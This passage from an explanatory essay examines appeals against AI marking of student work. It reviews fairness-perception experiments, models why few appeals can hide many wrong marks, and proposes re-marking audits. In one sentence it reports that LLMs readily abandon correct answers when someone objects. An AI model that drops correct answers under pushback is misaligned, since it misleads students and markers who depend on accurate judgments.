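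On this account, a right to appeal should make marking seem fairer even to a student who never appeals, because she knows a mistake could be corrected. The appeal might also give her a voice, provided she expects somebody to listen.

The experiments on algorithms only partly support this. In *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants*, Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios compared several ways for people to contest decisions about social media content. None made the decisions seem fairer, according to *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Draws and colleagues, 2023). In a 2022 study, Henrietta Lyons and colleagues examined how fair different kinds of appeal seemed. Yurrita and colleagues point out that this doesn't show whether being able to appeal makes a decision seem fairer.

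Yurrita and colleagues tested this by analysing the answers of 267 people who had read online about Kim, a fictional customer whose bank had used an algorithm to refuse a loan. They randomly varied whether the bank explained the refusal, whether an employee checked cases in which the algorithm had low confidence, and whether and how Kim could appeal. Some participants read that Kim could not appeal, others that Kim could object and send new information to the same system, and others that Kim could ask a different person to decide again.

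Either kind of appeal made the procedure seem fairer, while explanations made people think that the bank had informed Kim better. Human oversight made no detectable difference to how fair the procedure seemed, and the data were about seven times as likely if it had no effect as if it had one. People's views of the procedure predicted their overall sense of fairness more strongly than their views of the information did, which suggests that offering an appeal might do more for a university's reputation than adding another paragraph of comments.

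But people still didn't think that Kim had much say. These are the average ratings on a scale from −3 to 3:

| | No appeal | Appeal with new information | Appeal to a different person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim had a voice in the process | −1.84 | −0.81 | −0.65 |
| Kim had influence over the outcome | −1.69 | −1.21 | −1.30 |

The appeal had its largest effect on correctability, one of the seven items in the procedural fairness score. Asking whether Kim could get the decision corrected is close to asking whether an appeal existed, so part of the overall effect follows almost by definition. The improvement in voice is more interesting, though the ratings remained negative.

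Involving a human made no difference here but mattered a lot to the students in the choice experiment. The results may differ because the two experiments measured different attitudes and gave the humans different jobs. Kim's bank employee looked only at uncertain cases, while the students were choosing who would mark their work. Someone could well prefer a human marker but see little value in an employee who checks only some cases. The students also compared several arrangements, which draws attention to the differences, whereas each person who read about Kim saw only one. Those participants weren't all indifferent to human involvement, since 75 of the 267 asked for more of it in their comments.

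*Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?* (Martin and Waldman, 2022) also used invented scenarios, but about decisions by companies. Notices about the algorithm generally did little to make its decisions seem legitimate, though an appeal process could help.

People also care who hears the appeal. In *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review*, an online study, Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023) found that people with a greater desire for control over their lives had a stronger preference for human reviewers. They suggest that people expect a human to be easier to influence, and so more likely to give them the result they want. If so, students who ask for a human reviewer may want sympathy more than accuracy. They may also be wrong that humans are easier to influence, since LLMs readily abandon correct answers when someone objects.

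None of these experiments tested students who were challenging real marks. Nobody in the loan study lost a loan, and the results for appeals were similar whether the loan was for a house or a holiday, perhaps because neither loan was real. A student who fails a course and loses an appeal might trust the marking less than if she had been unable to appeal, but she might trust it more if the reviewer's reply explained what was wrong with her essay. To find out, researchers would have to ask the same students how much they trust the marking before they get their marks, afterwards, and again once they hear the result of any appeal.

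More trust is not always better. If students relax because they know they can appeal, they may check their marks less carefully, and the appeals process will then catch fewer mistakes. A university with poor software and a well-advertised appeals page could end up with students who are content despite many wrong marks. It would do better to aim for trust that rises and falls with the quality of the marking, which means publishing how often its checks find errors, even when that rate is high.

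### What a low number of appeals means

Students sometimes don't appeal because they are satisfied, but they also stay silent because they don't know that anything is wrong, don't know how to complain, or don't think it would help. Universities may therefore be wrong to treat a lack of appeals as evidence of satisfaction.

Suppose that two departments each use AI to mark 1,000 essays and each receive ten appeals, all of them justified:

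| | Department A | Department B |
|---|---|---|
| Students whose marks are too low | 20 | 200 |
| Of these, students who notice | 15 | 60 |
| Of those who notice, students who know how to appeal | 12 | 30 |
| Of those who know how, students who do appeal | 10 | 10 |

Only 1% of students appealed in each department, but Department A has corrected half of its low marks, while Department B has corrected one in twenty.

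Most of the students with low marks in Department B haven't noticed a problem. In a survey, they would probably say sincerely that they were satisfied. Whether students notice a problem depends a lot on what they can see. The essay student found her missing sources only because the software's comment included a number.

Students are also poor at detecting mistakes in their favour. Orgill and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which researchers deliberately made an automatic grader give wrong results. Students were less likely to suspect an error when the grader accepted a wrong answer, and they learned less as a result. Even students who notice have little reason to report a mark that is too high, so appeals are almost no guide to how often software is too generous.

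Other students notice but don't know what to do, including 30 of the 60 in Department B. They may not realise that software marked their essays, or may think that appeals are only for students who were ill. Similar reasons stopped some of the social media users in the survey described earlier from appealing.

The last 20 students know how to appeal and choose not to. Vaccaro and colleagues titled a paper "At the end of the day Facebook does what it wants", and a student who feels the same about a university won't spend an evening writing an appeal. Others may sensibly decide not to appeal because one more mark wouldn't change their grade, or may worry about annoying a lecturer who will mark their next essay.

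Nobody in the machine learning course asked for a regrade. The most favourable explanation is that the marks were good because instructors had checked them all. On a sample of five students' work, the AI agreed with each instructor at least as closely as the two instructors agreed with each other. On older assignments, however, its totals differed from those of the teaching staff by an average of between 4% and 20% of the available marks, so the quality of the final marks may have depended heavily on the instructors' checks.

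The class was also small. If each student had a 5% chance of requesting a regrade during the course, a class of 24 would produce no requests about 29% of the time. In a class that size, the instructors would know who had complained, and some of the instructors had built the software, which might have made a complaint feel more personal. Survey respondents rated their comfort with requesting a regrade at 4.0 out of 5, but only seven students responded, and a student who was nervous about complaining might have avoided the survey too.

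The share of appeals that succeed gives a little more information. If a department receives few appeals and upholds nearly all of them, as both of these departments do, perhaps only students with very strong cases appeal. If a department rejects nearly all its appeals, either the marking is good or the reviewers are too quick to defend it.

A better method is to re-mark some essays that nobody appealed, without showing the new markers the original marks. Department A has ten low marks left among its 990 other essays, so a random sample of 50 would probably contain one or none. Department B has 190 left, so a sample of the same size would contain nine or ten. Re-marking 50 essays would take about 17 hours at 20 minutes each.

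The department could also ask students with disappointing marks why they didn't appeal, and let them answer anonymously. Or it could test what happens when appealing is easier. Every student should keep the right to appeal, but a randomly chosen half of the class could get a "query this mark" link beside each criterion, while the other half gets only the usual page in the handbook. If the students with the link send in four times as many appeals and a similar share succeed, then many wrong marks had been going unchallenged. The experiment could also show whether an easy appeal makes students trust the marking more, which nobody has yet tested with real grades.

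These checks work best for mistakes like the miscounted sources. The essay student's mark for evidence would be harder to classify, because if a new marker gave her 3 instead of 2, the department still couldn't tell whether the first mark was wrong or whether she was one of the many students whose work two reasonable people would mark differently.
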